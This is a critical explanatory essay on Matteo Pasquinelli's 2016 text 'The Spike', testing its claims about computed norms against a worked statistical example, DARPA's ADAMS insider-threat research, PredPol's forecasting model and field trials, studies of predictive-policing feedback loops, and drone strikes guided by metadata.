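# Matteo Pasquinelli's "The Spike": Pattern Recognition, Anomaly Detection and Predictive Policing

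## What is "The Spike" and what does it argue?

In "The Spike: On the Growth and Form of Pattern Police", a 2016 essay, the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli argues that courts, clinics and police forces used to set the standards of normal behaviour, and that software now calculates them from records of what people do. Anyone who departs from the calculated pattern appears in the data as an anomaly, which the authorities treat as a threat.

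Pasquinelli wrote the essay to accompany "Nervous Systems: Quantified Life and the Social Question", an exhibition that ran from 11 March to 9 May 2016 at the Haus der Kulturen der Welt (HKW), an arts centre in Berlin. HKW organised it with the Tactical Technology Collective, a group of technologists and activists who work on the politics of data. In the exhibition's programme, *Nervöse Systeme*, the curators Franke, Hankey and Tuszynski (2016) describe a "fantasy" among states and institutions that with enough information they can predict and control threats, disasters and disruptions. Djordjevic's (2016) review, *Nervous Systems*, describes the show's three parts: a grid of artworks, a set of "triangulation" stations where scholars and activists supplied history and theory, and a White Room where visitors learned to secure their phones and avoid tracking. Pasquinelli's station dealt with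 algorithms, patterns and anomalies.

He was then a visiting assistant professor of media studies at the Pratt Institute in New York. HKW's *Matteo Pasquinelli*, a short biography from that time, places his work between political philosophy, media theory and the cognitive sciences. He now teaches philosophy of science at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, according to Meson Press' *Matteo Pasquinelli*.

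The English text appeared in the exhibition catalogue, *Nervous Systems*, a 388-page book from HKW and Spector Books. Its contents page lists the essay from page 276, among ten essays, while Pasquinelli cites pages 277–291. A Spanish translation by Carlos García Varela, *Despuntes*, followed in the Barcelona magazine Granta in November 2016, and Pasquinelli announced a German one in his own notice of *The Spike* (2016). The essay's subtitle echoes *On Growth and Form* (1917), in which the Scottish biologist D'Arcy Thompson explained the shapes of living things by mathematics and physical forces. Thompson drew a fish on a square grid, then bent the grid to produce the outline of a related species. Pasquinelli never mentions him, but the essay's main image is also a grid that bends.

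### Two earlier talks

Much of the material predates the exhibition. The idea of an algorithmic eye comes from Pasquinelli's 2014 talk *The Eye of the Algorithm*, which compared the sensors and data centres that record the climate with the systems that intelligence agencies use to intercept communications. Both collect enormous quantities of data and look for anomalies to forecast, unusual weather in one case and terrorism or anti-social behaviour in the other. Pasquinelli ended with perspective in painting, which he said had reached Florence from the mathematicians of Baghdad and let Europeans see depth in a picture and, with it, a new kind of public space. He argued that political thought now needed a similar way to see into the world's data. The talk was mainly about capitalism and mentioned policing only in passing.

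Pasquinelli made anomaly a central theme the following winter, in a talk on 29 January 2015 at transmediale, a Berlin festival of art and digital culture. His panel took place in the HKW auditorium, according to transmediale's *All Watched Over by Algorithms* (2015). In the abstract of his talk, *Anomaly Detection* (2015), he gives algorithms that search large bodies of data two main functions. Pattern recognition finds regularities by statistical methods, and anomaly detection finds the cases that depart from them. He calls pattern and anomaly "the two sides of the same coin of algorithmic governance". An anomaly shows up only against a regular background, and a pattern emerges only when the calculation evens out differing tendencies. The essay repeats these sentences almost word for word. The English text calls the evening-out a "median equalization", which is a statistical operation. García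 Varela's Spanish translation changes this to an "equidistance" between tendencies, losing the hint of how a norm might come out of a calculation.

A report from the time, transmediale's *Algorithms Under Fire at Conference* (2015), records two more points that went into the essay. Pasquinelli argued that the hunt for anomalies produces apophenia, the habit of seeing a meaningful pattern where there is none. He also argued that algorithms must become tools of resistance, though he "didn't lay out a course for how this should unfold".

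### From the archive to the datascape

"The Spike" opens by describing data that have accumulated until the numbers form a space, with curves, waves, clusters and ridges, whose overall shape algorithms can detect. Pasquinelli considers this change as important as the revolutions of Copernicus and Darwin. They removed humanity from the centre of the universe and of nature, and he says computing ends human supremacy in thought, because machines store more than people can remember and calculate on a scale beyond human thinking. He gives no argument for the comparison, and little in the rest of the essay depends on it.

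More of the argument depends on the history that comes next, though the essay covers it in a few sentences and gives no example. The old archives of states and institutions kept registers in the form of a grid: a row for each person's name, and columns for age, sex, class, medical history and criminal record. Modern bureaucracy extended the grid, which became the database when statistics met the first mainframe computers. When Pasquinelli reused the passage in a glossary entry, *Metadata Society* (2018), he added the example of the 1890 United States census, which ran on punched cards from the firm that became IBM. He writes that the census already contributed to the sorting of Americans by race.

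The terms for this change come from two French philosophers, Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze. Foucault, who worked in such archives, wrote of "the abnormal", the kind of person whom medicine, law and psychiatry define as deviating from a norm. He used "discipline" for the power that prisons, schools, factories and barracks exercise when they confine people and train them individually. In 1990, Deleuze proposed that discipline was giving way to "control", which follows people continuously through data banks without confining them and adjusts, or "modulates", the flows in which they move. A data bank represents a person as what Deleuze called a "dividual", a bundle of separate traits, such as a location, a purchase and a list of phone contacts, which an analyst can split up and recombine with other people's traits.

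Pasquinelli adds his own stage to this sequence, the metadata society, in which power and profit come from analysing large stores of metadata. Metadata are data about a communication or an act, such as who called whom, when and where, but not its content. In the essay, this stage begins around 1998 with Google's first data centre, nicknamed the Cage. The 2018 entry adds that the period of consolidation ended in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The term "metadata society" predates the essay, and Celis (2015), in *The Machinic Temporality of Metadata*, had already adopted it for a new phase of Deleuze's control.

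The essay then returns to images, which need careful reading. Pasquinelli says that databases have burst out of the grid, since newer "NoSQL" systems do not store records in fixed tables and so allow connections in endlessly many dimensions. But a table with two hundred columns already describes points in two hundred dimensions. The newer systems changed how engineers store and link records, which does not determine the geometry of the data. Pasquinelli also recalls that on 3 March 1953 the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli started running self-replicating numbers on a computer at Princeton, in a universe of 512 cells. Pasquinelli sees this as the first time the digital matrix curved, and adds that perhaps everyone has since become an automaton in a larger one. The experiment is a fact of computing history, but the curve and the automaton are metaphors.

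### The pattern police

"The Spike" argues that norms are now computed instead of set by institutions. In Foucault's world, an official filling in a register relied on categories from experts, such as a psychologist or criminologist who had already defined "asocial behaviour". Pasquinelli claims that a machine now computes that category in real time, and nobody needs a stable classification. In a later chapter in English, *Arcana Mathematica Imperii*, he writes that the norm is "no longer validated from above, but statistically computed from below".

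"The Spike" argues that a program that looks for anomalies needs a pattern to measure them against, and that this pattern comes from the data and isn't fixed in advance by any law or textbook. It concludes that whoever runs the calculation also decides who counts as deviant, without having to write a rule that anyone could read or dispute. The first claim, that the program needs a pattern, is true almost by definition. The second, that the pattern comes from the data, is about how particular systems work and needs evidence.

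The essay gives two examples as evidence. The first, covered in a single sentence, is PredPol, software that police forces use to forecast crime in large cities. The second is ADAMS (Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales), a $35 million project at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. ADAMS was meant to search data from large institutions such as the army, including email traffic, phone location, social media and bank activity, for signs that a soldier was about to become homicidal or suicidal, or that an innocent insider was about to turn malicious. Pasquinelli thinks "pattern police" is a more accurate name for this kind of work than the marketing term "social analytics".

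Both examples fit poorly with Pasquinelli's claim that police protocols and state institutions no longer regulate the norm of behaviour. A police department decides to use PredPol, and a military agency paid for ADAMS. In each case an institution chose the data, defined the purpose and kept the power to act on the result. "From below" accurately describes where the data come from but is misleading about who is in charge. The examples support a weaker reading much better, in which institutions still enforce the line between normal and abnormal but have handed the job of drawing it to software.

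Djordjevic, writing about the exhibition's treatment of predictive policing, took the opposite view of where patterns originate, concluding that algorithms catch only those their programmers have determined beforehand. If that is right, the norm still comes from above, through the people who decide what to measure. Pasquinelli partly allows for this when he says that gender, race and class are also patterns that can emerge from data and that computation then reinforces. He describes machine learning as an automated bureaucracy that quietly strengthens whatever conduct already prevails. Such a norm arises from data that older institutions have shaped.

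Pasquinelli uses the spike as an image for the person or event that does not fit. Ordinary habits form gentle waves in the surface of the data, and an anomaly appears as a peak. He describes the peak as stubborn and in revolt against the geometry around it. This vivid description implies intention, but someone may stand out in phone records because of a new job or a family wedding. Pasquinelli draws support from Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher of medicine, who held that the abnormal comes second in logic, because it presupposes a norm, but first in life, because people draw up a norm only after something has gone against it.

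"The Spike" then argues that agencies searching for meaning in apparently meaningless data will find some, whether or not it is there. Pasquinelli's example is drone strikes in Pakistan on weddings that, he says, looked like terrorist meetings in the data. The paranoia also spreads to the agencies' opponents, who begin to see a design in everything, and to people with no part in the conflict, who learn a new rule: do not spike. Afghan villagers know that drone operators may read any change in their daily routine as a threat. Someone using a search engine hesitates to enter the same word too often, in case it fits a psychological profile. This passage is the most memorable in the essay and the least supported. The claim is plausible, but Pasquinelli cites no survey, interview or court record to show that people behave this way, and the essay gives no means of judging how common such caution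 is or whether it lasts.

### The reversal

Pasquinelli ends the essay by asking whether hiding can work at all. He asks how anyone without data centres of their own could oppose the companies that dominate the world's computing, how realistic obfuscation and deception are in the long run, and whether invisibility is really the best strategy. These questions are somewhat pointed, since he contributed to an exhibition with a White Room where visitors practised avoiding trackers. He prefers the approach of data activists, who analyse data for their own political ends.

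His reason is based on the idea of the dividual. If a machine can assemble a pattern from fragments of many people's lives, then the pattern belongs to the group, and no member could have seen it alone. In a sentence he reused several times, he writes that metadata "disclose the collective and political nature that is intrinsic to all information". He calls the collective figures that can be assembled from dividuals "condividuals". An intelligence agency may assemble such a figure in order to police it, but the technique is not limited to agencies.

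Those in power see the spike as abnormal behaviour that they must modulate, but from the standpoint of collective intelligence it is the birth of a new pattern beyond the normal and the sign of a form of life larger than the individual. The last line orders the reader to "spike!", which reverses the earlier rule. The Spanish translation, "¡Despuntad!", adds a second meaning, because *despuntar* means to stand out and also, of a plant or the dawn, to begin to show.

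The essay describes this second side more than it argues for it. It is reasonable to claim that groups have patterns which only large-scale analysis can reveal, and data activism shows that people outside the state can use the same methods. But it does not follow that a given spike signals a new form of life. The soldier whom ADAMS was meant to catch on his way to a killing is also a spike, and Pasquinelli offers no way to tell him from the beginnings of something better. He also doesn't say who should take up the essay's invitation first. A reader in Berlin can do so at little risk, but people in the Afghan villages he uses as an example stay inconspicuous because a drone may be overhead.

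## How does a statistical pattern become a norm?

The thesis that software now computes norms depends on the claim that pattern and anomaly define each other. According to the English text of "The Spike", as quoted in Pasquinelli's 2017 chapter *Arcana Mathematica Imperii*, an anomaly shows only "against the ground of a pattern regularity", and a pattern emerges "only through the median equalization of diverse tendencies". If both claims are true, a single operation creates both the norm and the deviant, and no psychologist or legislator has to describe either in advance.

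### A worked example

A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, who send an average of 50 messages a day with a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation measures how widely the figures spread around the average. The company's software flags anyone who sends more than 80 messages a day, which is three standard deviations above the average. If the figures follow a bell curve, only about one person in 740 exceeds that threshold. The software would flag an employee who sends 90 messages, four standard deviations above the average.

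The company then hires 20 people who send 90 messages on average, with the same spread. This raises the mean slightly, to about 50.8, and also widens the spread. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the mixed group is the variance within each group, here 100, plus p(1 − p) × 40², where p is the newcomers' share of the staff and 40 is the gap between the two averages. With 20 newcomers, the gap adds about 31 to the variance, so the standard deviation rises from 10 to the square root of 131, or about 11.4. With 1,000 newcomers, the gap adds 400 to the variance.

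| Newcomers | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | Someone who sends 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 80 | 4.0 deviations above the mean, flagged |
| 20 | 50.8 | 11.4 | 85.1 | 3.4 deviations above, flagged |
| 44 | 51.7 | 12.8 | 90.2 | just under 3 deviations above, not flagged |
| 1,000 | 70 | 22.4 | 137.1 | 0.9 deviations above, not flagged |

Everyone behaves the same way in every row, yet the same 90 messages are a glaring anomaly in the first and unremarkable in the last. No manager wrote a rule about how many messages are too many. To this extent the example supports Pasquinelli, because the norm follows what most people do and changes when the population changes.

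The newcomers stop being flagged long before they are "most people". Once there are 44 of them, about 4 per cent of the staff, the typical newcomer falls below the threshold, because a few extreme figures have a large effect on the mean and a larger one on the standard deviation. The median, the middle figure when all the employees are ranked, is much harder to shift. If the company measured the centre by the median and the spread by the median distance from it, scaled so that the original staff still scored 10, the software would go on flagging 90 messages until about 180 newcomers had arrived. A group of 100 would therefore be normal by the first method and deviant by the second. An engineer has to choose the method, and that choice determines who is flagged, although the term "median equalization" makes the process sound automatic.

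The example also shows one way an average could become a rule that people obey. Suppose the 20 newcomers hear about the flag and cut back to 50 messages on average. The spread narrows again and the threshold falls from 85 to 80, so a colleague who has always sent 83 is now an anomaly. The software is then measuring behavior it helped to cause. The essay's warning not to spike depends on this mechanism, which works only where people know, or guess correctly, what the software counts.

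The example does not support the idea that the norm comes entirely from below. Someone at the company decided to count messages rather than, say, customer complaints, and to flag only high counts, so an employee who sends nothing goes unnoticed at five standard deviations below the mean. Comparing the employee with the whole company was also a choice, since 90 messages is exactly average among the newcomers. People also supply the reasons for calculating the score, and the manager must still decide whether 3.4 calls for a warning or a bonus.

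"The Spike" contrasts the computational norm with the institutional norm as if the first had replaced the second. Pasquinelli is more careful in the 2017 chapter, where he writes that computation automates the work of institutions and that pattern recognition has "expanded and, in some cases, replaced" the institutional norm. The word "expanded" describes the company well.

### Models that keep their outliers

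One kind of statistics averages away the differences between people, but larger models do not depend on this averaging in the same way. Schwerzmann (2024), in *From Enclosure to Foreclosure and Beyond*, compares how the two treat outliers, the cases far from the rest. A statistician wants a fairly simple model that explains the data. A few extreme cases can ruin such a model, so the statistician decides which ones to leave out, and others can see and dispute that decision. A large machine-learning model is meant to predict, and it has enough parameters to fit any data, even random noise. Rare cases improve its predictions, so engineers keep these "edge cases" and generate artificial ones when there are too few real ones.

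This weakens the second half of the essay's sentence, because a pattern can emerge without anyone flattening the minority into the average. The minority may still be subject to norms, however. A model that also used each employee's department might learn that people in the new department send about 90 messages, and stop flagging them. If it flagged unusually low counts as well as high ones, it would now flag a member of that department who sent 50. Each group would then have its own norm, tighter than the earlier company-wide one.

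Schwerzmann reaches a similar conclusion from the artificial cases, which have to resemble the original data and so confirm its norm even while they add variety. Better coverage of minorities also makes it harder for people in those groups to escape identification by the state or by companies. Schwerzmann argues conceptually, from how engineers train such models, and does not measure the effect on any group.

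### ADAMS: looking for the insider

Security agencies, by contrast, look for outliers because one of them may be a culprit. The essay's main example, DARPA's ADAMS program, followed a shooting at Fort Hood, a military base in Texas, where an army psychiatrist killed 13 people on 5 November 2009. DARPA afterwards asked researchers for ways to find anomalies in very large datasets. In *Algorithmic Reason*, a book on how states and companies govern through algorithms, Aradau and Blanke (2022) quote the agency's estimate that one year of data on Fort Hood's roughly 65,000 personnel would form a network of nearly 15 million points and 4.68 billion links. That is about 200 links a day for each person. DARPA wrote that no established technique could find anomalies in so much data at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

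*How DARPA Does Big Data* (2012) reports that one part of the $35 million programme was a two-year, $9 million project by a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology under the computer scientist David Bader. The programme is now complete. DARPA's summary of it, *Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales*, gives the first application as detecting harmful "or possibly inadvertent" acts by a trusted individual, which includes someone who leaks a file by mistake as well as a spy. The agency hoped to catch people "before or shortly after they turn", according to Dark Reading's *DARPA Developing Tech To Stop Insider Threats*.

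The research used a narrower range of data than the essay describes. According to Georgia Tech, the data consisted of computer logins, emails, instant messages and file transfers from workplaces where people had explicitly agreed to monitoring.

In several published tests, researchers took records of real computer use at a company, and a separate "red team" inserted traces of invented misconduct for the software to find. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013), by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues from the defence contractor SAIC and four universities, describes this approach. Some of their algorithms looked for statistical oddities, and others for scenarios the researchers already suspected. *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (2014), by Young, Memory and colleagues, reports a harder test on eight months of data. The developers had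 never seen or thought of the inserted scenarios and did not know when they occurred, but the prototype detected a large variety of them.

*Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, named after the prototype, extends the test to 16 months. The researchers pooled the results of many detectors, none of them trained on labelled examples of past offences. The pool came within five per cent of the best single detectors, which the researchers could identify only once they knew the answers. This is useful because nobody can know beforehand which detector will suit the next offender. But the result only compares detectors with one another, and does not show how many innocent people an employer's security office would have to investigate for each guilty one. The offences were also staged, and they involved the misuse of an organisation's computers. Detecting them is very different from predicting that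 a healthy soldier will become a killer, the essay's first case.

The tests give mixed evidence about where the norm comes from. The detection of scenarios that nobody had described is good evidence for Pasquinelli, because the software had only the regularities in the data to work from. But in *Use of Domain Knowledge to Detect Insider Threats in Computer Activities*, Young, Goldberg and colleagues relied on experts to select the features that the algorithms would examine and to point out activity that the experts already associated with insider threats. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* also lists such prior knowledge among the reasons for the system's success. The system therefore included the security profession's idea of a suspicious employee before it detected any anomalies.

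### From anomaly to abnormal

A flag in such a system marks an unusual stretch of computer use, whereas Foucault's abnormal is a kind of person. Pasquinelli moves from the first to the second in a single sentence, writing that the anomaly answers to Foucault's definition of the abnormal in the age of metadata. In 2017 he again conflates "the abnormal, the social anomaly, and deviation from the norm".

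Canguilhem, whom the essay cites in support, distinguished "anomaly" from "abnormal". Aradau and Blanke explain that in *The Normal and the Pathological* he traces "anomaly" to the Greek *an-omalos*, meaning uneven or rough, and that people wrongly connect it with *nomos*, the Greek for law. For Canguilhem, an anomaly is an irregularity that one can describe without judging it, whereas to call something abnormal is to judge it by a norm. A person whose heart lies on the right side of the chest has an anomaly but may be perfectly healthy, and an anomaly can even be an improvement. The etymology would have suited the essay's image of a spike as an unevenness in a landscape of data, but on Canguilhem's account such an unevenness is not a reason for the police to intervene.

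The essay quotes Canguilhem's remark that the abnormal is logically second but existentially first. Pasquinelli correctly introduces this as a remark about the abnormal, and adds that it also applies to anomaly detection. However, the quotation in the Spanish version replaces "abnormal" with "anomaly" and "existentially" with "in essence". The first change matters more, because it removes the distinction between anomaly and abnormality that Canguilhem drew earlier in the same book.

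It also spoils the argument. The history of ADAMS illustrates well how the abnormal can come before the norm, since a massacre happened first and a programme to calculate normal behaviour followed. A statistical anomaly, however, does not come before the norm. The employee with her 90 messages was there before the software, but she was not an anomaly until the software had a mean to compare her with.

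### Aradau and Blanke's rival account

Claudia Aradau, a scholar of international politics, and Tobias Blanke, who works on computing in the humanities, start from the distinction that Pasquinelli passes over. In *Governing others* (2017), they argue that security agencies used to picture the dangerous person as an enemy or a "risky abnormal" and now produce that person as an anomaly, which is neither. The anomalies they describe appear as isolated dots, spikes over time and oddly placed points in a network. Their later book does not cite Pasquinelli, and their account is best read as a rival to his account of the same practices rather than a reply to him.

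Aradau and Blanke argue that anomaly detection does not need the categories on which Foucault's experts relied. A psychiatrist had to give a patient a diagnosis, and a statistician sorted people into groups of high and low risk. An algorithm that searches a network only has to find a point whose connections differ from those of the points around it. Aradau and Blanke give the example of Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. An NSA slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and also recorded that he worked for Al Jazeera. His profession did not remove the suspicion, because the analysis was based on his travel and phone contacts and did not depend on assigning him a single correct identity. They add that such a finding is hard to contest. Unlike a patient disputing a diagnosis, Zaidan would have had to dispute a small discrepancy in data he could not see.

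Researchers working with US Air Force support also differ from "The Spike" in their emphasis on "small" changes. They advised looking for slight departures from the usual pattern because a person with something to hide will try to look ordinary. If agencies search this way, Pasquinelli's image of a towering peak is misleading, and so is the rule of conduct he draws from it, since someone who takes care not to spike may be exactly the person the agencies want.

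Canguilhem's distinction between the anomalous and the abnormal is sound, but Aradau and Blanke's own evidence suggests that agencies ignore it and still look for the abnormal. A presentation on XKeyscore, an NSA program for searching internet data, advised analysts to find unknown terrorists by looking for "anomalous events". The examples were someone whose language is out of place in the region, someone who uses encryption, and someone who searches the web for "suspicious stuff". The last of these is a judgement from the start and involves no statistics. Aradau and Blanke note how easily security professionals move from talking about anomaly to talking about suspicion. DARPA similarly moved from anomaly to abnormality when it presented ADAMS, according to Dark Reading, as a way to tell "normal and abnormal behaviors" apart.

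Pasquinelli's best answer is to grant that "anomaly" and "abnormal" mean different things but maintain that they now serve the same purpose, which is to pick out the people on whom an authority may act. He could draw on his 2017 chapter, where he writes of the algorithms used in policing and security that "even when they are wrong, they positively produce reality", and adds that the norms already present in old data influence the calculation of new ones. If the police arrest someone because of a mistaken flag, the arrest enters the records and is used in the next calculation as a fact about that person. In this way, an anomaly can become an abnormality without any expert having defined what is abnormal.

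The answer is good, but it means he can no longer sharply oppose computational norms to institutional ones. If the response turns an anomaly into an abnormality, then the police force, army or employer that responds still plays a large part in setting the norm. In the imaginary company, the manager who decides what to do about the employee with 90 messages plays that part.

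## Do crime prediction and drone targeting work as the essay says?

PredPol, the only police software that "The Spike" names, ranks small squares of a city by expected crime. It does not look for unusual people. Its developers borrowed the mathematics from research on earthquakes, which raise the chance of aftershocks nearby.

### How PredPol ranks places

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, divide the map into cells of 150 by 150 metres. The expected rate of crime in cell n at time t is

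λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the cell's background rate, which the program estimates from the past 365 days. The sum covers the earlier crimes in that cell, which happened at times tᵢ. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how fast that effect fades. The program finds these values by estimating which past crimes were "aftershocks" of others, refitting the model to that estimate, and repeating until the values stop changing much. It then prints the 20 cells with the highest rates on a map for the next shift, and officers patrol them when they have time.

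Suppose θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. Cell A has a background rate of 0.03 crimes a day and no recent crime. Cell B has a background rate of only 0.01, but had burglaries one day ago and three days ago. Those burglaries add 0.018 and 0.015, which brings B's rate to 0.043, above A's. After another week without a crime, B's rate falls to 0.026, below A's again. Even at a rate of 0.043, a crime would occur in B on only about one day in 24.

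Anomaly detection systems like ADAMS flag cases that don't fit the regularities in the data, while PredPol uses such regularities to pick out cells on a map. The essay calls both techniques "pattern police", but its advice not to spike makes no sense for PredPol, because a resident who changes her routine does not change her street's rank. Pasquinelli could have seen this, since his 2017 chapter quotes the company's statement that it uses only the type, place and time of past crimes.

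A case from Chicago would have been a better example for Pasquinelli. In late 2013 a police commander there visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent record, to warn him against committing further crimes. McDaniel was on a "heat list" of about 400 people whom an algorithm had picked out as likely to be involved in violence. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) opens with his case.

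### The trials in Kent and Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues compared the software with police crime analysts, who placed the same number of boxes on the same maps. Officers in Kent, England, never saw either set of boxes, so the trial there tested only accuracy. Over 58 days, the software's boxes in Maidstone contained 9.8 per cent of the relevant crimes and the analyst's contained 6.8 per cent. In Sevenoaks the figures were 6.8 and 4.0 per cent. The boxes covered little more than a thousandth of the land. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the software's boxes contained 4.7 per cent of the crimes and the analyst's 2.1 per cent.

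The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day on the task and worked mainly from files on where prolific offenders lived and worked and whom they knew. These files are much closer to Foucault's archive of dangerous individuals than anything in PredPol, which removed information about individuals from Kent's forecasts.

Three Los Angeles divisions also tested whether the maps reduced crime. On each of 510 division-days between November 2011 and January 2013, a random draw decided whether officers received the software's map or the analyst's, and the officers did not know there were two kinds of map. On the software's days, more patrol time in the boxes was associated with less crime. At average patrol levels, the reduction was 7.4 per cent, or 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week. The effect on the analysts' days was about half as large and not statistically significant.

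The accuracy result is fairly solid. The crime result is weaker, because the draw determined which maps officers used but not how long they patrolled. Officers visited the boxes when they were free, and they are freer on days with little crime, so some of the link may reflect low crime leading to more patrol time. Two of the seven authors had founded PredPol, and five held stock in it. A later paper from the same group, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler's *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), acknowledges that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the software's maps prevented more crime than the analysts' maps.

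### Race, class and the feedback loop

Several studies of PredPol bear on the essay's claim that computation reinforces patterns of race and class, though none of them looked at gender.

Their results depend on what "reinforces" means. If it means that the software sends police to the places where they already make most of their arrests, the evidence is good. The Markup (2021), an American newsroom that investigates technology, analysed 5.9 million real predictions for 38 cities and counties, which a reporter at Gizmodo had found on an unsecured server. The most-targeted neighbourhoods had larger shares of Black and Latino residents than the jurisdictions as a whole, and in 27 of the 38 they also held a disproportionate share of poor households. (The server also held files for customers abroad, one of whom was using PredPol to predict protests in Bahrain.)

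The company answered such criticism by pointing out that its algorithm contains no data on race, but Jackie Wang's *This Is a Story About Nerds and Cops* (2017) had already argued that geography is a proxy for race in segregated cities. Wang also argues that a model which treats crime like an earthquake ignores how police and lawmakers decide what to record as crime. A fraud on Wall Street, for instance, does not appear on the map. She adds that the company gave half-price deals to departments that promised testimonials, and that no disinterested party had confirmed its results. She is more careful than Pasquinelli in holding that algorithmic policing accompanies the older, repressive kind and has not replaced it.

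In its stronger sense, "reinforces" means that the software makes the existing disparity worse, and the evidence for this comes from simulations. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crime and compared the output with drug use as estimated from a national health survey. Estimated use was spread fairly evenly across the city and was about equal among racial groups, yet the algorithm would have directed police to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers find 20 per cent more crime wherever the software sends them. Once those extra crimes entered the records, the gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted areas kept growing.

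PredPol's defenders object that the product does not forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights statistics group HRDAG, Lum replies that drug crime is the offence for which an independent measure exists, and that any police data will be skewed by where officers look and who calls them. This fairly defends the general warning, but it does not show how large the skew is for burglary, which victims usually report themselves.

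Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, show mathematically why the source of the reports matters. They model patrols with an urn that holds red balls for one neighbourhood and black balls for another. Each day someone draws a ball, returns it, and sends the only officer to the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. When the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and the starting balls, and the system does not correct itself towards an equal split. When the officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to one and 11 per cent of visits to the other, the second eventually gets every patrol.

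Residents' reports can greatly weaken this feedback loop, since they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If reports and police discoveries count equally, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives the 10 per cent neighbourhood 46.4 per cent of the patrols, close to its fair share of 47.6 per cent. But their simulation of PredPol still drifted from the true rates when it included reported crimes. A department can prevent the loop with a correction that Ensign and colleagues propose. If police spend 90 per cent of their time in one district, the department discards 90 per cent of the incidents they discover there.

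The limited field evidence goes against the stronger claim. Brantingham and colleagues examined arrests from the Los Angeles trial and found no significant difference in their racial make-up between days when police used the software's predictions and days when they used the analysts'. The software's boxes had about twice as many arrests as the analysts' boxes, but they also had roughly twice as much crime, and the number of arrests per crime was no higher. The Markup likewise found, in the 11 departments that supplied arrest records, that arrests in an area stayed the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime there that day.

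But the Los Angeles comparison is between software and human analysts, and both may send police to the same kinds of neighbourhood. It also leaves out stops and searches that did not end in arrest. In another study from 2018, which The Markup describes, a team led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The team had found a way to reduce the disparity, though it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. PredPol did not adopt the method, saying that it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. Pasquinelli is right that computation carries existing patterns of race and class forward. There is a good argument that it may also deepen them, especially for offences that police discover themselves, but this has not been shown.

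### Plainfield and the end of PredPol

Two years later The Markup compared the forecasts for one city, Plainfield, New Jersey, with reported crimes. Its report, *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), covers 23,631 predictions between February and December 2018 for places where no patrol went. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below half a per cent.

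That number is low partly because the city recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in those months. Even a perfect forecaster issuing that many predictions would have scored about 1.4 per cent, unless its boxes overlapped. The 2015 trials instead measured the share of crimes that fell inside a box. *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), The Markup's account of its method, reports that share as well. It was 34 of the 336, or 10 per cent, about what the software achieved in Maidstone. The reporters used boxes somewhat larger than the company's, which favours the software. A program can look respectable by this measure and still look useless to an officer who would have to visit hundreds of empty boxes for each crime.

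Police in Plainfield ignored the predictions. The department paid $20,500 for the first year, but its records show visits to 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and officials attributed all of those visits to coincidence. "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," Captain David Guarino told The Markup. This may be the most awkward finding for the essay, because the computer produced its pattern every day without governing anybody.

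PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. In 2023 *Wired* reported that the company would close at the end of that year. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the code that predicts crime. Companies still sell software that directs patrols. SoundThinking (2025) reports that the number of customers for its own patrol tool, ResourceRouter, more than doubled in 2024.

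### The wedding strikes

The essay's other, far graver case is the drone strikes on weddings in Pakistan, but Pasquinelli names no wedding or date. His 2017 chapter does give a specific case, though in Yemen, where a US drone fired four missiles at a wedding convoy near the town of Radda on 12 December 2013 and killed 12 people. Citing an article in *The Nation*, he adds that the United States had bombed at least eight wedding parties since 2001. He then says that statistical algorithms had "blindly selected" these targets.

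The deaths near Radda are well documented, but no public evidence shows that a program chose the convoy because it looked like a gathering of insurgents. A 2014 Human Rights Watch report, *A Wedding That Became a Funeral*, concluded that some, if not all, of the dead may have been civilians. US and Yemeni officials said that the target was Shawqi al-Badani, whom they described as an al-Qaeda leader, and that he escaped. If that is true, this was not a signature strike, in which attackers choose targets by behaviour alone, without knowing who they are. Phone data may have helped to find al-Badani, but that would be tracking a known person.

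Signature strikes did take place, and Pasquinelli is right to take them seriously. He quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, as saying "we kill people based on metadata." The remark confirms that metadata guided killings, but it doesn't show how much of the choosing software did and how much analysts did by watching video, listening to calls and reading informants' reports.

### SKYNET and false alarms

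Pasquinelli suggests that the software is SKYNET, an NSA program that became public in 2015 through leaked slides. It took the metadata of 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan, such as their journeys and contacts, and scored each person by similarity to a few known couriers for militant groups. As he notes, this is supervised learning, in which a program starts from labelled examples and looks for similar cases. So SKYNET, too, differs from the anomaly detection the essay describes. A person with an unvarying routine could score highly if that routine resembled a courier's.

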